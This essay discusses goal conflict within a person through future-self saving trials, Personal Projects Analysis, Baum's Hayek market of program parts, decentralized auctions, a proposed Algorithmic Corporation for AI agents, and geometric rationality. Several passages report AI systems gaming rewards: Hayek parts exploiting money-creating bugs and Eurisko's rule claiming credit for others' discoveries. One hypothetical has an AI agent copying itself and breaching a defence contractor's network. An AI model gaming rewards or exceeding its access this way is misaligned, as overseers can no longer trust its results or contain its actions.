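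In the next two experiments, people used a slider on a web page to choose how much of an imaginary salary to put towards retirement, up to 10 per cent. In the first, 42 students saw either their present or their aged face beside the slider. After the researchers excluded two extreme answers from the group with aged faces, that group chose 6.8 per cent and the other chose 5.2 per cent. But the aged face smiled as saving went up and the present face smiled as it went down, so the students may have just moved the slider towards a smile. Hershfield and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with neutral faces. Among the 38 adults in the final analysis, those who saw their aged face chose 6.2 per cent and those who saw their present face chose 4.4 per cent. Those who saw their aged face also reported feeling more similar to their future selves, though again the difference just missed significance.

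The four small experiments are encouraging because their results point the same way. But none included people who saw no face, so it is unclear whether the old faces raised saving or the young ones lowered it. Moving a slider also costs nothing, since someone who gives her future self 7 per cent of an imaginary salary has no less to spend that evening.

Hershfield and colleagues think that, for saving, it doesn't matter whether a person really changes, because she has one legal identity and the money will reach her later self however distant that self now feels. Even if Marta feels no connection with the woman who will buy the vat, that woman will still own whatever is in the jar.

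### Real deposits in Mexico

Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023), in *Saving for retirement*, tested the method with real savers in August 2018. They randomly divided all 48,853 of a Mexican pension manager's clients who used a particular savings app into two groups, and sent each client eight messages over the month. The control group's messages urged them to save. The other group's messages invited them to meet their future selves on a web page, where they could take a photograph of themselves and see it aged by about 20 years. Below the aged photograph, the page asked how much they wanted to save so that the person in the picture could live well. About 45 per cent of that group opened the page, and 28 per cent took a photograph.

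The researchers had registered two main outcomes on participation in advance, whether people signed up for recurring deposits and whether they made any voluntary contribution. They added one-time deposits to the analysis later, because they realised they had left out something of practical interest. The supplement from Robalino and colleagues gives these results:

| Outcome | Control group | Difference in the group offered aged photographs |
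|---|---|---|
| Any voluntary contribution | 14.9% | −0.1 points |
| Recurring deposits | 13.7% | −0.4 points |
| One-time deposits | 1.5% | +0.2 points |

Neither of the registered outcomes changed significantly, and both moved slightly in the wrong direction. The one positive result is that 412 people made a one-time deposit, compared with 355 in the control group. Robalino and colleagues correctly describe this as a 16 per cent increase, but the difference is 57 people out of more than 24,000. It narrowly passes the usual significance test and would fail one that corrected for testing three outcomes.

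The amounts are harder to interpret. The group offered photographs made one-time deposits worth about 1.68 million pesos in total, 54 per cent more than the control group's 1.09 million. Since so few people made these deposits, a handful of large ones could account for much of the gap. The increase averages 24 pesos per person across the whole group, with a margin of error from a loss of about 11 pesos to a gain of about 60. Robalino and colleagues prefer a statistical model meant for data with many zeros, and with it they do find a significant increase in the size of one-time deposits. They also estimate that a nationwide version would generate about 470 pesos of savings for every peso spent. That estimate multiplies the same uncertain 24 pesos by 2.2 million app users, so the true return could be anywhere from nothing to excellent.

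The trial can't show why the extra people made deposits, and Robalino and colleagues acknowledge that the photographs may simply have drawn attention to the decision. Even if the photographs changed how people saw their future selves, closeness is only one of the things that could have changed. *A test of a triadic conceptualization of future self-identification*, which reviewed 71 articles, distinguishes closeness from how vividly people imagine the future self and how positively they feel about it. An aged photograph could help someone imagine their future self more vividly without making them feel closer to it.

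Imagining the future has had better results elsewhere. Anett John and Kate Orkin (2022) found that women in rural Kenya who practised visualising different paths their lives could take later saved more and took more precautions for their health. The exercise asked the women to think about the consequences of their actions, so it tested much more than a feeling of closeness to a future self.

Of the three outcomes measured in Mexico, recurring deposits are the most like Marta's 20 euros every Saturday, and the photographs had no detectable effect on them. Feeling close to a later self may help someone make a single deposit, but there is little evidence here that it keeps them putting money in a jar for four years.

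### Personal Projects Analysis

Marta also has to fit her saving around everything else she cares about. In the early 1980s the Canadian psychologist Brian Little developed a way to study this, called *Personal Projects Analysis*. A person lists her current projects, which may be as large as raising a child or as small as clearing out a cupboard. She then chooses about ten and rates each on qualities such as importance, enjoyment, difficulty, stress and how much control she has over it.

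In a *cross-impact matrix*, a person rates how much each project helps or hinders each of the others, from −2 for a very harmful effect to +2 for a very helpful one. Here is how Marta might fill one in, with invented ratings.

| Effect of the project below on: | Cheese | Neighbours | Canal history | Saving for the vat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | – | +1 | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| Neighbours | 0 | – | +1 | 0 | +1 |
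| Canal history | −1 | −1 | – | −1 | −3 |
| Saving for the vat | +1 | 0 | −1 | – | 0 |

The cheesemaking brings in money for the vat and gives her something to take to the neighbours, but it fills the Saturdays when the archive is open. The neighbours help with the canal history because some of them remember the boats. The history doesn't benefit them, and it takes time and money for archive fees away from everything else.

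Two projects can affect each other differently, and the matrix records each effect separately. A single score for the whole matrix hides how much the projects help and harm one another. Marta's ratings add up to −1, close to the 0 she would get if her projects never affected one another, yet the harmful effects total −6 and the helpful ones +5. Michaela Riediger and Alexandra Freund (2004) measured the two kinds of effect separately and found that people whose goals interfered with one another tended to have lower well-being, while people whose goals helped one another tended to put more into pursuing them.

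A matrix without negative numbers doesn't by itself show that a person is unified. Suppose one agent used a body by day and another used it by night, and neither got in the other's way. Their matrix would be full of zeros, but by Rovane's standard they would be two agents, because neither would take account of the other's decisions. Someone could also end the conflict among her projects by giving up all but one, but nobody would say that she had learned to hold many projects together.

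Conflict between projects doesn't rule out a fixed utility function either. For the agent with the square-root function, every extra hour of cheesemaking leaves an hour less for the neighbours, so it would enter negative numbers in the matrix in both directions, even though it makes every choice using a single function. The matrix only records how projects affect one another under current circumstances, so it can't show how Marta would divide her hours if those circumstances changed.

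### Conflict and well-being

Robert Emmons and Laura King used a similar matrix in *Conflict Among Personal Strivings* (1988). A *striving* is something a person typically tries to do, such as make a good impression, and is usually broader than a project. Strivings can conflict without competing for time or money. For example, someone may try both to seem cleverer than she is and to always be honest. Emmons and King asked a few dozen undergraduates to list 15 strivings each and judge how success in one would affect the others. They also measured ambivalence, or mixed feelings about a single striving.

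Students with more conflict and ambivalence reported more negative feelings, depression and physical complaints. Those with more conflict also visited the university health centre more often. When Emmons and King followed the students up a year later, the earlier ratings predicted physical complaints. In a second small study, they sampled what students were thinking and doing during the day, and found that the students thought more about their conflicting strivings but acted on them less. If that holds for other people, a person with unresolved conflict can worry about several projects without working on any of them, much like Korsgaard's Jeremy on the night before his exam.

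Later evidence supports the link with distress but leaves its cause unclear. A meta-analysis by Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal (2017), *Goal Conflict and Psychological Well-Being*, found that people with more goal conflict tended to have lower well-being and more distress. Some studies measure conflict with a matrix and others ask people directly whether their goals get in each other's way, so an average across them may combine different things. Depression might also lead a person to see more conflict among the same goals.

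A survey of more than 200 young adults, described in the University of Exeter's *Goal conflict linked to psychological distress*, found that goal conflict and ambivalence were both associated with symptoms of anxiety and depression. Neither predicted that the symptoms would worsen over the following month. A month may be too short for such an effect to appear, but the result does not support the idea that conflict causes distress.

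Jordan Etkin, Ioannis Evangelidis and Jennifer Aaker (2015) found in experiments that leading people to see more conflict among their goals made them feel shorter of time, even if the goals weren't competing for time. Marta's 13 free hours may feel like much less on a day when her projects seem to conflict.

Kelly, Mansell and Wood (2015), in *Goal conflict and well-being*, reviewed the evidence on conflict between goals, ambivalence, the gap between how people see themselves and how they would like to be, and how far people pursue goals that fit their own interests and values. All four were related to well-being, but the evidence was weakest for conflict between goals. This fits rather well with Frankfurt's view that wholehearted people can still have conflicting desires. Having to choose between two things you love may do less harm than being unsure whether you want to love one of them.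 If so, the negative numbers in Marta's matrix are less worrying than they look, as long as she doesn't resent the canal history for taking up Saturdays she would have spent in the shed.

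## The Hayek machine, a program whose parts pay each other

Marta's matrix records that the cheesemaking helps pay for the copper vat, but neither it nor Salamon's sketch of inner "businesses" explains how one part of a mind could pay another. In the 1990s Eric Baum, a computer scientist at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, built a program whose parts pay each other. He called it Hayek, after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that prices bring together knowledge that no single person has.

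Baum presented the first version of the Hayek machine in 1996, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*. His rules drew on *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), which proposed running computers as markets and argued that trade and prices could combine many local decisions into sensible behaviour by a large system.

### One auction after another

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe a later version in detail. It has hundreds of parts, which they call agents, and each is a short piece of code with some money attached. The program faces a puzzle, such as a pile of coloured blocks, and usually earns a reward only by solving it. It decides what to do by holding auctions:

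1. Each part tries out its moves on a simulated copy of the puzzle and produces a number, in effect an estimate of what the resulting position is worth.
2. It bids that number, or all its money if it has less.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction and becomes the owner of the puzzle.
4. The new owner makes its moves on the real puzzle.
5. It collects any reward that follows, and also the winning bid in the next auction.

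The first parts are random code, and most of them are useless. A part with enough money makes a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy some starting money and takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. Every part also pays a small tax on the computing time it uses. If a part's money falls below its starting sum, the program deletes it and returns what is left to its creator. Parts cannot borrow, so even a part with a very good move can bid only the money it has.

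This example uses invented figures to show how the money moves, and it leaves out the tax and the payments to creators. Suppose three parts solve a puzzle that pays 10. A cleaner takes wrong blocks off a stack, a stacker puts the right ones on, and a closer declares the stack finished. At first each bids 1 when its turn comes. Then mutated rivals appear that do the same jobs but bid more.

| | Cleaner | Stacker | Closer |
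|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone bids 1 | pays 1, gets 1 | pays 1, gets 1 | pays 1, gets 10 |
| A rival closer bids 9 | pays 1, gets 1 | pays 1, gets 9 | pays 9, gets 10 |
| A rival stacker bids 8 | pays 1, gets 8 | pays 8, gets 9 | pays 9, gets 10 |
| A rival cleaner bids 7 | pays 7, gets 8 | pays 8, gets 9 | pays 9, gets 10 |

In the first row the closer makes all the profit, although it could have done nothing without the other two. Competition for the closer's job then raises the price of a finished stack, which makes stacking profitable, and competition among stackers does the same for cleaning. By the third row the cleaner earns 7 for work that the world never rewards directly. The cleaner has no information about the final reward and needs only a buyer for a clean stack.

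Baum and Durdanovic report a real chain of bids from Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides toy cars to free one from a traffic jam. Solving the puzzle paid 13, and the winning bids were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9. The first three winners each sold the position for more than they had paid. The fourth bought it for 13.7. It also won the next auction, where it paid itself, and then collected the 13. It lost about 0.7 on this puzzle but was making money on others.

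### Everything has an owner, and nobody prints money

This economy depends on two rules. The first is that everything belongs to some part. Hayek satisfies it by auctioning the whole puzzle at once, so that only the owner can change it, sell it or collect the reward. An owner can keep the puzzle by outbidding the other parts and paying itself. The second rule is that trade conserves money, so whatever one part pays, another receives.

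Payments between parts therefore cancel out. In the last row of the table, the three parts together gain 3, which is the reward of 10 minus the 7 the cleaner paid at the start, when there was no previous owner to receive it. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if every part accepts only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the world pays the whole system. The rivals in the table don't quite fit this, because they profit from incumbents that bid too little. But that opportunity shrinks as bids rise, and after that a newcomer has to solve puzzles more cheaply or solve more of them.

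In some runs, Baum and Durdanovic tested the rules by giving new parts money from outside the economy, and more than once a bug in the code created money. Each time, the parts soon exploited the new source of income and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. If a seller received two coins for every one the buyer paid, two parts could both get rich by selling the same puzzle back and forth without working on it.

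The economy can also fail by losing money. When Baum and Durdanovic set the tax on computing time too high, it collapsed into more or less random code. A reward that has to support a chain of several hundred parts probably leaves each too little to pay much tax.

To break the ownership rule, they picked the winner of each auction by lottery, with higher bids having better odds. Some researchers had recommended this as an improvement. It meant that a part that had nearly solved a puzzle might have to sell it cheaply to another that would wreck it. The economy never solved stacks of more than six blocks and made no progress on Rubik's cube. These runs were otherwise identical to the normal ones, so they are good evidence that secure ownership improved the economy's performance.

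### The bucket brigade and a parasite

John Holland, an American pioneer of programs that evolve, had tried something similar in the 1980s. In his *bucket brigade*, simple rules bid for the right to act, and each winner pays its bid to the rules that acted just before it. The reward moves back along the chain of rules, like buckets passed along a line of people at a fire.

But Holland's system let many rules be active at once, and the rules active when a reward arrived usually shared it. A rule could therefore profit just by being active at the right moment, even if it had made things worse. Baum and Durdanovic compare this to a pasture that nobody owns, which farmers ruin because each gains by overusing it. They report that programs of Holland's type rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules.

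Writing the rules by hand is also difficult. A chain lasts only if bids tend to rise along it, because each part has to sell for more than it paid. A human programmer would naturally give urgent rules the highest bids, but urgent rules often have to come first. Those rules would then sell for less than they paid, and the program would go bankrupt.

Eurisko, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around the same time, used scores instead of money. It invented rules of thumb and scored each for its worth. One new rule soon reached almost the highest possible score, and Lenat couldn't see why. Whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, this one was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Hayek has no such list, so to share in the reward, a rule like this would have had to buy the puzzle and then either solve it or sell it for more than it paid.

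### Blocks and cubes

The main test of Hayek was Blocks World. The program must copy a model stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time among three other stacks. It earns nothing for a partial copy. Baum and Durdanovic started with tiny stacks and used bigger ones as the program improved. In some runs they supplied a useful instruction that counts how many blocks, from the bottom up, already match the model.

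| Method | With the counting instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek | almost 90% of 200-block stacks in the best run | stacks of about 50 blocks |
| Neural network that learns to evaluate positions | stacks of about 8 | stacks of about 4 |

Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs instead of an economy of small ones, handled only about four blocks, even though it used the same programming language as Hayek. The neural network's results came from an easier version of the task, in which the program didn't have to detect that it had finished.

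Hayek did much better than the rival methods, but Baum and Durdanovic ran most of those themselves and may have tuned them less well than Hayek. Planning programs, which know the goal in advance and search for a solution to each puzzle separately, had already solved puzzles with 100 blocks in a simpler arrangement. People can also easily write a short program that solves Blocks World at any size.

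The parts evolved into a few cleaners, about a thousand stackers that each tried a different shuffle, and some closers, though nobody designed these roles. Almost every part bid roughly a multiple of the number of correct blocks its moves would leave, plus a constant. When a wrong block lay near the bottom of the stack, all these bids were low, and a cleaner won because its constant was higher. Once the stack was clean, whichever stacker could add the most correct blocks won. Hundreds of parts acted one after another, and none contained a plan for copying 200 blocks.

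The economy failed when the next block it needed lay under five or ten others and no stacker had a way to reach it. It also failed to solve Rubik's cube completely. It learned to restore 80 per cent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40 per cent of those scrambled with 30. In other runs, which started from thoroughly scrambled cubes, it put about ten of the small cubes in place and then stopped improving. Baum and Durdanovic's explanation is that, as the cube gets closer to solved, it takes a longer sequence of turns to make progress without undoing earlier work, and random mutation almost never produces such a sequence. Prices can reward a good part only after some other process has produced it.

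Hayek solved 15 of the 40 Rush Hour puzzles across all its runs, but at most nine in any single run. Genetic programming solved none of the original puzzles, only easier versions with some of the cars removed.

### Who would pay for the canal history?

Hayek shows that a currency can coordinate parts that have no information about the overall goal. The parts choose one move at a time without a planner, and their wealth carries over from one puzzle to the next. This is much of what Marta needs on a Saturday morning. Bankruptcy also affects a wasteful part in roughly the way Salamon hopes it affects dead money.

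Hayek has no reason of its own to solve puzzles. Baum and Durdanovic decide what earns a reward, and the parts respond to whatever pays. When a bug made something else pay better, the parts didn't build the stacks, and none of them would have gained by correcting this. Tiffany Aching, by contrast, would mind if the villagers praised her for a cheese she knew was bad.

Marta's canal history earns nothing, so in such an economy the world would never pay the part of her that works on it. That part would soon go bankrupt unless something inside Marta paid it. But if it could pay itself whenever it judged its own work worthwhile, as Salamon's inner businesses seem to, it would be creating money from nothing, with results like those in Baum's experiments. The payment would have to depend on something the part can't fake, such as whether neighbours who remember the boats recognise them in what she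 has written.

### Auctions with clones

Baum had noticed informally that a part ought to bid the total reward the program can expect if that part acts now and the best parts act afterwards. For twenty years nobody proved that parts pursuing their own profits would settle on such bids. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved this for a redesigned auction.

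In the bucket brigade and in Hayek, the winner pays what it bid, so it gains by bidding just enough to win. Chang and colleagues used a *Vickrey auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a position is worth 10 to a part and the next bid is 6. The part pays 6 whether it bids 7 or 10. It does best to bid exactly 10, because a lower bid could lose the position when the price is less than 10, and a higher bid could win it when the price is more than 10.

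This can break Baum's second rule. If the previous owner receives the highest bid, 10, but the winner pays only 6, 4 coins come from nowhere. The winner could even bid 1,000 and still pay 6, and earlier parts would then earn far more than the position they produced is worth. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. Bids can also get stuck. Suppose a position is worth 1 to one part and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first part wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by paying 100 for something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid, and the worse part keeps acting.

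Their remedy is to give every part a clone with the same abilities. A position is worth the same to both, so when both bid honestly, the two highest bids are equal and no money appears or disappears. Chang and colleagues proved that when every part bids honestly, none can gain by bidding differently, and the society acts in the best possible way. The proof doesn't guarantee that parts that start out ignorant will learn to bid honestly.

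In one of Chang and colleagues' experiments, a society had to walk along a row of positions to a reward at the far end within 20 steps. Societies without clones didn't find the best route. The society that learned fastest had clones, and its sellers received exactly what buyers paid. In another version with clones, sellers received slightly more than buyers paid, which was enough to cause a bubble in which the part that walked the wrong way outbid the part that walked the right way. Baum and Durdanovic had learned the importance of conserving money partly from their own bugs, and Chang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of auction and different learning methods.

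A further experiment tested what happens when the goal changes. The society could call on three ready-made skills: opening a door, reaching a green square and reaching a blue one. The experimenters first rewarded it for reaching green, then for reaching blue. The society adapted much faster than a single learner that chose among the same three skills. Chang and colleagues suspect this is because separate parts can adjust without disturbing one another. Fewer of the society's internal settings had shifted than the single learner's, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

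Each part in these societies can be completely short-sighted, responding only to the current auction, because the next buyer's bid already includes the value of later rewards. Ainslie's interests need personal rules to work towards a distant goal, but these parts don't, as long as another part will buy their half-finished work. Unlike Baum's parts, Chang's are a fixed set and have no purse, so they can't save or go bankrupt.

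### The Algorithmic Corporation

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a more ambitious use of property, to turn a changing group of AI agents into lasting units with stable goals. They imagine a household in 2030 that asks an AI agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems connected the house through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

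Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need to establish. *Thin identity* connects an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. *Thick identity* sorts the AIs themselves into separate, persistent agents with coherent goals. They think the law needs thick identity because owners can't watch everything their agents do, and a penalty deters an agent only if it falls on the agent that misbehaved and hinders its goals.

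Their solution is a new kind of company, the *Algorithmic Corporation* or A-corp. Humans own it and must register as its owners, but AIs run it. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court. One or more AI managers hold a secret digital key that controls everything the company has, and they can issue weaker keys to other AIs. One AI might have permission to inspect the network settings, and another to spend up to 100 dollars. The law treats anything done with a valid key as the company's own act, so the company can't escape blame by saying an AI exceeded its authority.

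Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from this arrangement in two ways. The first is through incentives. Whatever an AI is trying to do, it needs money and, above all, computing power, without which it can't run. A manager that gives the main key to an AI with different goals may lose everything, and no court will help it, so it will share full control only with AIs it is confident have the same goals. Suppose one copy of an AI has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second research taxis to the airport, and extend its permissions only as it becomes more confident that they want the same thing.

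Exact copies of an AI may not be safe partners either. If each copy's goal is to be the one that helps users, each has a reason to keep the company's money for itself. A copy can trust another with the money if both have the goal that users get help, no matter which copy provides it.

The second way is selection. Managers will make mistakes and may not fully know their own goals. A company whose managers want different things will waste its money as each tries to spend it first, until it can't pay for computing power and dies. The surviving companies will tend to have managers who work toward the same goals. Arbel and colleagues call A-corps "markets for personal identity". They also suggest treating the company as the agent that survives, even after every AI inside it has been replaced.

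Hayek gives their argument some support, since bankruptcy turned random code into a stable, well-organised economy. But bankruptcy didn't sort the parts by their goals. A cleaner and a closer worked together because each could sell to the other, whether or not they had anything else in common. An A-corp might likewise stay in business for years under managers who agree on little except how to make money, as some human firms do. Baum's bugs also suggest that, because selection favours whatever brings in money, an A-corp with perfectly coherent goals could thrive on fraud wherever the courts fail to notice it.

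The AIs also have less control over the property than it first appears. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the human owner could take all the company's money as dividends and close the company. They reply that an owner whose company is doing well might rationally let its AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. That may be true, but then an AI's reason to look after the company's money depends on the owner's goodwill.

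Shruti Rajagopalan rejects the approach in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. The law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but each has acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. The A-corp partly meets this objection because it has registered owners, but they don't run the company.

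Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026). If such companies are created, researchers could check their records to see whether AI managers really keep the main key from AIs with different goals, or give it to whichever one will do the job for the least money.

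## A couple that prefers to flip a coin, and fair ways to combine aims

An auction gives the next move to the highest bidder, so a part that earns nothing, like the one behind Marta's canal history, gets no say. People who share a household often want a fairer rule. Alice and Bob are a married couple who must choose one city to live in for the rest of their lives. Alice wants Atlanta and Bob wants Boston, equally strongly, and neither sees anything good in the other's choice. They would rather flip a coin than settle on either city, because that gives each of them a chance.

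The story of Alice and Bob is adapted from Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. His version is more complicated and includes a possible move to California. He models the couple as a single agent, and he thinks it makes sense for one person to treat her different kinds of wants in the same way. So we can read Alice and Bob as two parts of one mind. Marta would face their choice if her only chance to take a cheesemaking course fell on the only day the canal company opened its private records.

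### What Harsanyi's theorem rules out

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi asked how a group's preferences should depend on those of its members. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he assumed that every member obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the group obeys them too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' functions, apart from a constant that affects no choice:

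U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The group is indifferent whenever its members are, so its expected utility depends only on theirs.
2. Flip a coin between two lotteries. Each member's expected utility is now halfway between what the two lotteries gave her. The group obeys the axioms as well, so its expected utility is also halfway between.
3. The only formulas that always turn halfway points into halfway points are weighted sums, plus a constant.

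For the couple, give each person 1 for the city they want and 0 for the other, and let p be the chance of Atlanta. Alice's expected utility is p and Bob's is 1 − p, so the weighted sum is

w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p)

This is a straight line in p. If Alice's weight w is more than one half, the line is highest at Atlanta for certain, and if w is less than one half, it is highest at Boston for certain. If w is exactly one half, the line is flat, and the couple is indifferent between the two cities and any coin flip between them, fair or biased. The couple therefore never strictly prefers the coin. The same is true of any other agent with a fixed utility function, however many things it values, because the expected utility of a lottery is an average of the utilities of its outcomes and can't be higher than the highest of them.

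This objection to Harsanyi is much older than Garrabrant's couple. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) argued that a society can reasonably prefer a fair lottery to handing a prize to one of two equally deserving people. Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate the idea with two patients who need the same kidney. It may be equally good for either to get it, and still better if the one who goes without had a fair chance.

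Diamond accepted independence for a single person, who he thought could care only about how things turn out. He rejected it for a society, which also has an interest in how it makes the choice. If cheesemaking and the canal history are only projects Marta weighs from one point of view, she has nobody to be unfair to. But if a part of her has been waiting for years to see those records, she may have some reason to give that part a chance.

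### Multiplying expected utilities

Garrabrant instead multiplies the parts' expected utilities. For Alice and Bob the product is p(1 − p). It is 0 if they choose either city for certain, 0.21 if Atlanta has a 30 per cent chance, and peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. A couple that maximises the product therefore strictly prefers a fair coin to either city and to any biased coin. Garrabrant calls this *geometric rationality* because it ranks lotteries by a geometric average of the parts' expected utilities, which can give some parts more weight than others. A fixed-utility agent is the special case with only one utility function. *Unpacking geometric rationality*, by a reader who found the original explanation hard to follow, explains the idea in smaller steps.

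The couple has to average over the coin's results before multiplying. If they multiplied first, each city would score 1 × 0 = 0, and so would any coin flip between them. The couple would then just be a fixed-utility agent with an unusual utility function.

No utility function fits the couple's preferences, so they must break at least one of the four axioms, specifically independence. Atlanta and Boston both score 0, so the couple is indifferent between them. If each is mixed with a one-half chance of Boston, Atlanta becomes a fair coin flip between the two cities, which scores 0.25, while Boston is unchanged and still scores 0. Adding the same chance of Boston to both options has turned indifference into a strict preference, which independence rules out. The other axioms hold because every lottery gets a single score that changes smoothly with the chances.

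*On The Independence Axiom* compares the dispute over this axiom to geometry, where Euclid's flat space turned out not to be the best description of the universe.

Multiplying also removes the need for an exchange rate between one part's utility and another's. If we multiply all of Alice's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times larger and the ranking stays the same. But the product does need a meaningful zero. Suppose we give Alice 11 for Atlanta and 10 for Boston, which describes her own preferences just as well as 1 and 0. The product is then (10 + p)(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0, so the couple moves to Boston without flipping a coin. John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining uses the same kind of product and sets each side's zero at what it would get if the talks failed. That is reasonably clear for a couple, who could live apart, but it is much less clear what a part of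 Marta would get if its talks with the rest of her failed.

The coin is useful only when there is no good compromise. If Alice and Bob would each get 0.6 from a third city, the product there is 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the coin, and the sum is higher too. Marta can usually compromise by dividing her time. If she maximises the product of her hours of cheesemaking and her hours with neighbours, rather than their sum, she spends 6.5 of her 13 hours on each, however much she values an hour of either. A fixed-utility agent could do the same by using the product as its utility function, because no chance is involved.

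### Keeping to the bargain

In Garrabrant's full story, Bob's preference for Boston is stronger than Alice's for Atlanta, so if those were the only options they would choose Boston. But Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which he would love and which Alice would like about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job, and to Atlanta if he doesn't, since Bob has already done so well out of the plan in expectation. These invented utilities produce that pattern:

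| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.0 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.4 | 16.8 |

Boston beats Atlanta when they are the only options, and loses to it when the couple mixes the same chance of California into both.

Suppose the job falls through, and someone offers to let the couple switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they recalculate, Boston scores higher, so they pay for a choice they could have made for free at the start. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, which is a form of resolute choice. They made a fair bargain covering everything that might happen, and Bob's share of it was his excellent chance of California.

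Even a simple coin flip requires this loyalty to the plan. Once the coin lands on Atlanta, the couple is certain to go there if they accept the result, and by their rule another flip would be better. Unless they treat the first flip as binding, they will keep flipping and never decide. The economist Mark Machina told a similar story about a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets a treat. The loser asks for another toss, and she tells him that he has had his chance.

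One critic objects that Bob would still be happier in Boston, and that his promise only makes going there less attractive. The critic thinks the couple could do better with insurance, where Bob gets Boston and more than makes it up to Alice. Garrabrant agrees that if one of them could compensate the other at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities and then compensate whoever loses out. He chose a large decision because nobody can easily compensate a spouse for a lifetime in the wrong city. Marta's parts often can compensate each other, since a part that loses this Saturday can have the next two.

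### The flood that never came

Anna Salamon thinks an economy may violate independence too, and credits the idea to Garrabrant. In a footnote to *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, she observes that an economy has no fixed utility function, because people with different goals gain and lose money and influence. Someone who cares a lot about an event may spend money preparing for it and then have less influence if it doesn't happen.

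To see how this could work inside a mind, suppose Marta's cheesemaking part and her canal part hold 100 euros each, and each part's wishes count in proportion to its money. She has a free week in spring. The cheesemaking part rates a week in the shed at 6, and the canal part rates a week in the archive at 5. Multiplying each rating by that part's money gives the shed 600 and the archive 500, so the shed wins.

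Suppose there is also a small chance that the canal will flood over the winter. The cheesemaking part spends 50 euros on sandbags for the shed, and the winter stays dry. Its share of the money has fallen from a half to a third, so the archive wins by 500 to 300. The canal doesn't flood in either case, but the chance of a flood has changed what Marta wants to do when there isn't one, which independence forbids.

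A sceptic can correctly point out that a dry winter with 50 euros' worth of sandbags is a different outcome from a dry winter without them, and a fixed-utility agent might also buy sandbags. But that agent's rate of exchange between cheese and canals would stay the same afterwards, whereas Marta's has shifted towards canals.

Salamon calls the economy only a "maybe-example" of another stable kind of mind. Economies become better at getting things done over time, but she doesn't know any mathematics for how an economy could protect itself against invaders, thieves or people who take over its central bank.

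### Parts with different forecasts

Parts can also gain and lose influence without spending anything, if they disagree about what will happen. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people who build a machine to act for both of them. They want its policy to be *Pareto-optimal*, which means that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Each judges a policy by her own beliefs. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the machine always chooses what maximises

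w₁·P₁·E₁ + w₂·P₂·E₂

Here P₁ is the probability the first person assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given what the machine did. E₁ is her expected utility from now on, according to her own beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are the same for the second person. So the machine gives more weight to the wishes of whoever has better predicted its observations.

Suppose Marta's cheesemaking part and canal part start with weights of 0.5 each. The first puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.8, and the second puts it at 0.4. If it rains, we multiply each part's weight by the chance it gave to rain, which gives 0.4 and 0.2. Scaled to add up to 1, the new weights are 2/3 and 1/3. After another rainy day with the same forecasts, they are 4/5 and 1/5. If the first day had been dry, they would have been 1/4 and 3/4. This is the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities, but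 here it revises how much each part's wishes count.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains why both sides would agree to this. In its example, a different Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20 units. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

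No fixed weights can produce that policy. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it cuts the cake in half, and above 2/3 it gives Alice everything. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 it can choose between the options on either side, but then either Alice or Bob can expect at most 20. The better policy is in effect a bet between Alice and Bob, which the robot settles when it sees the cake.

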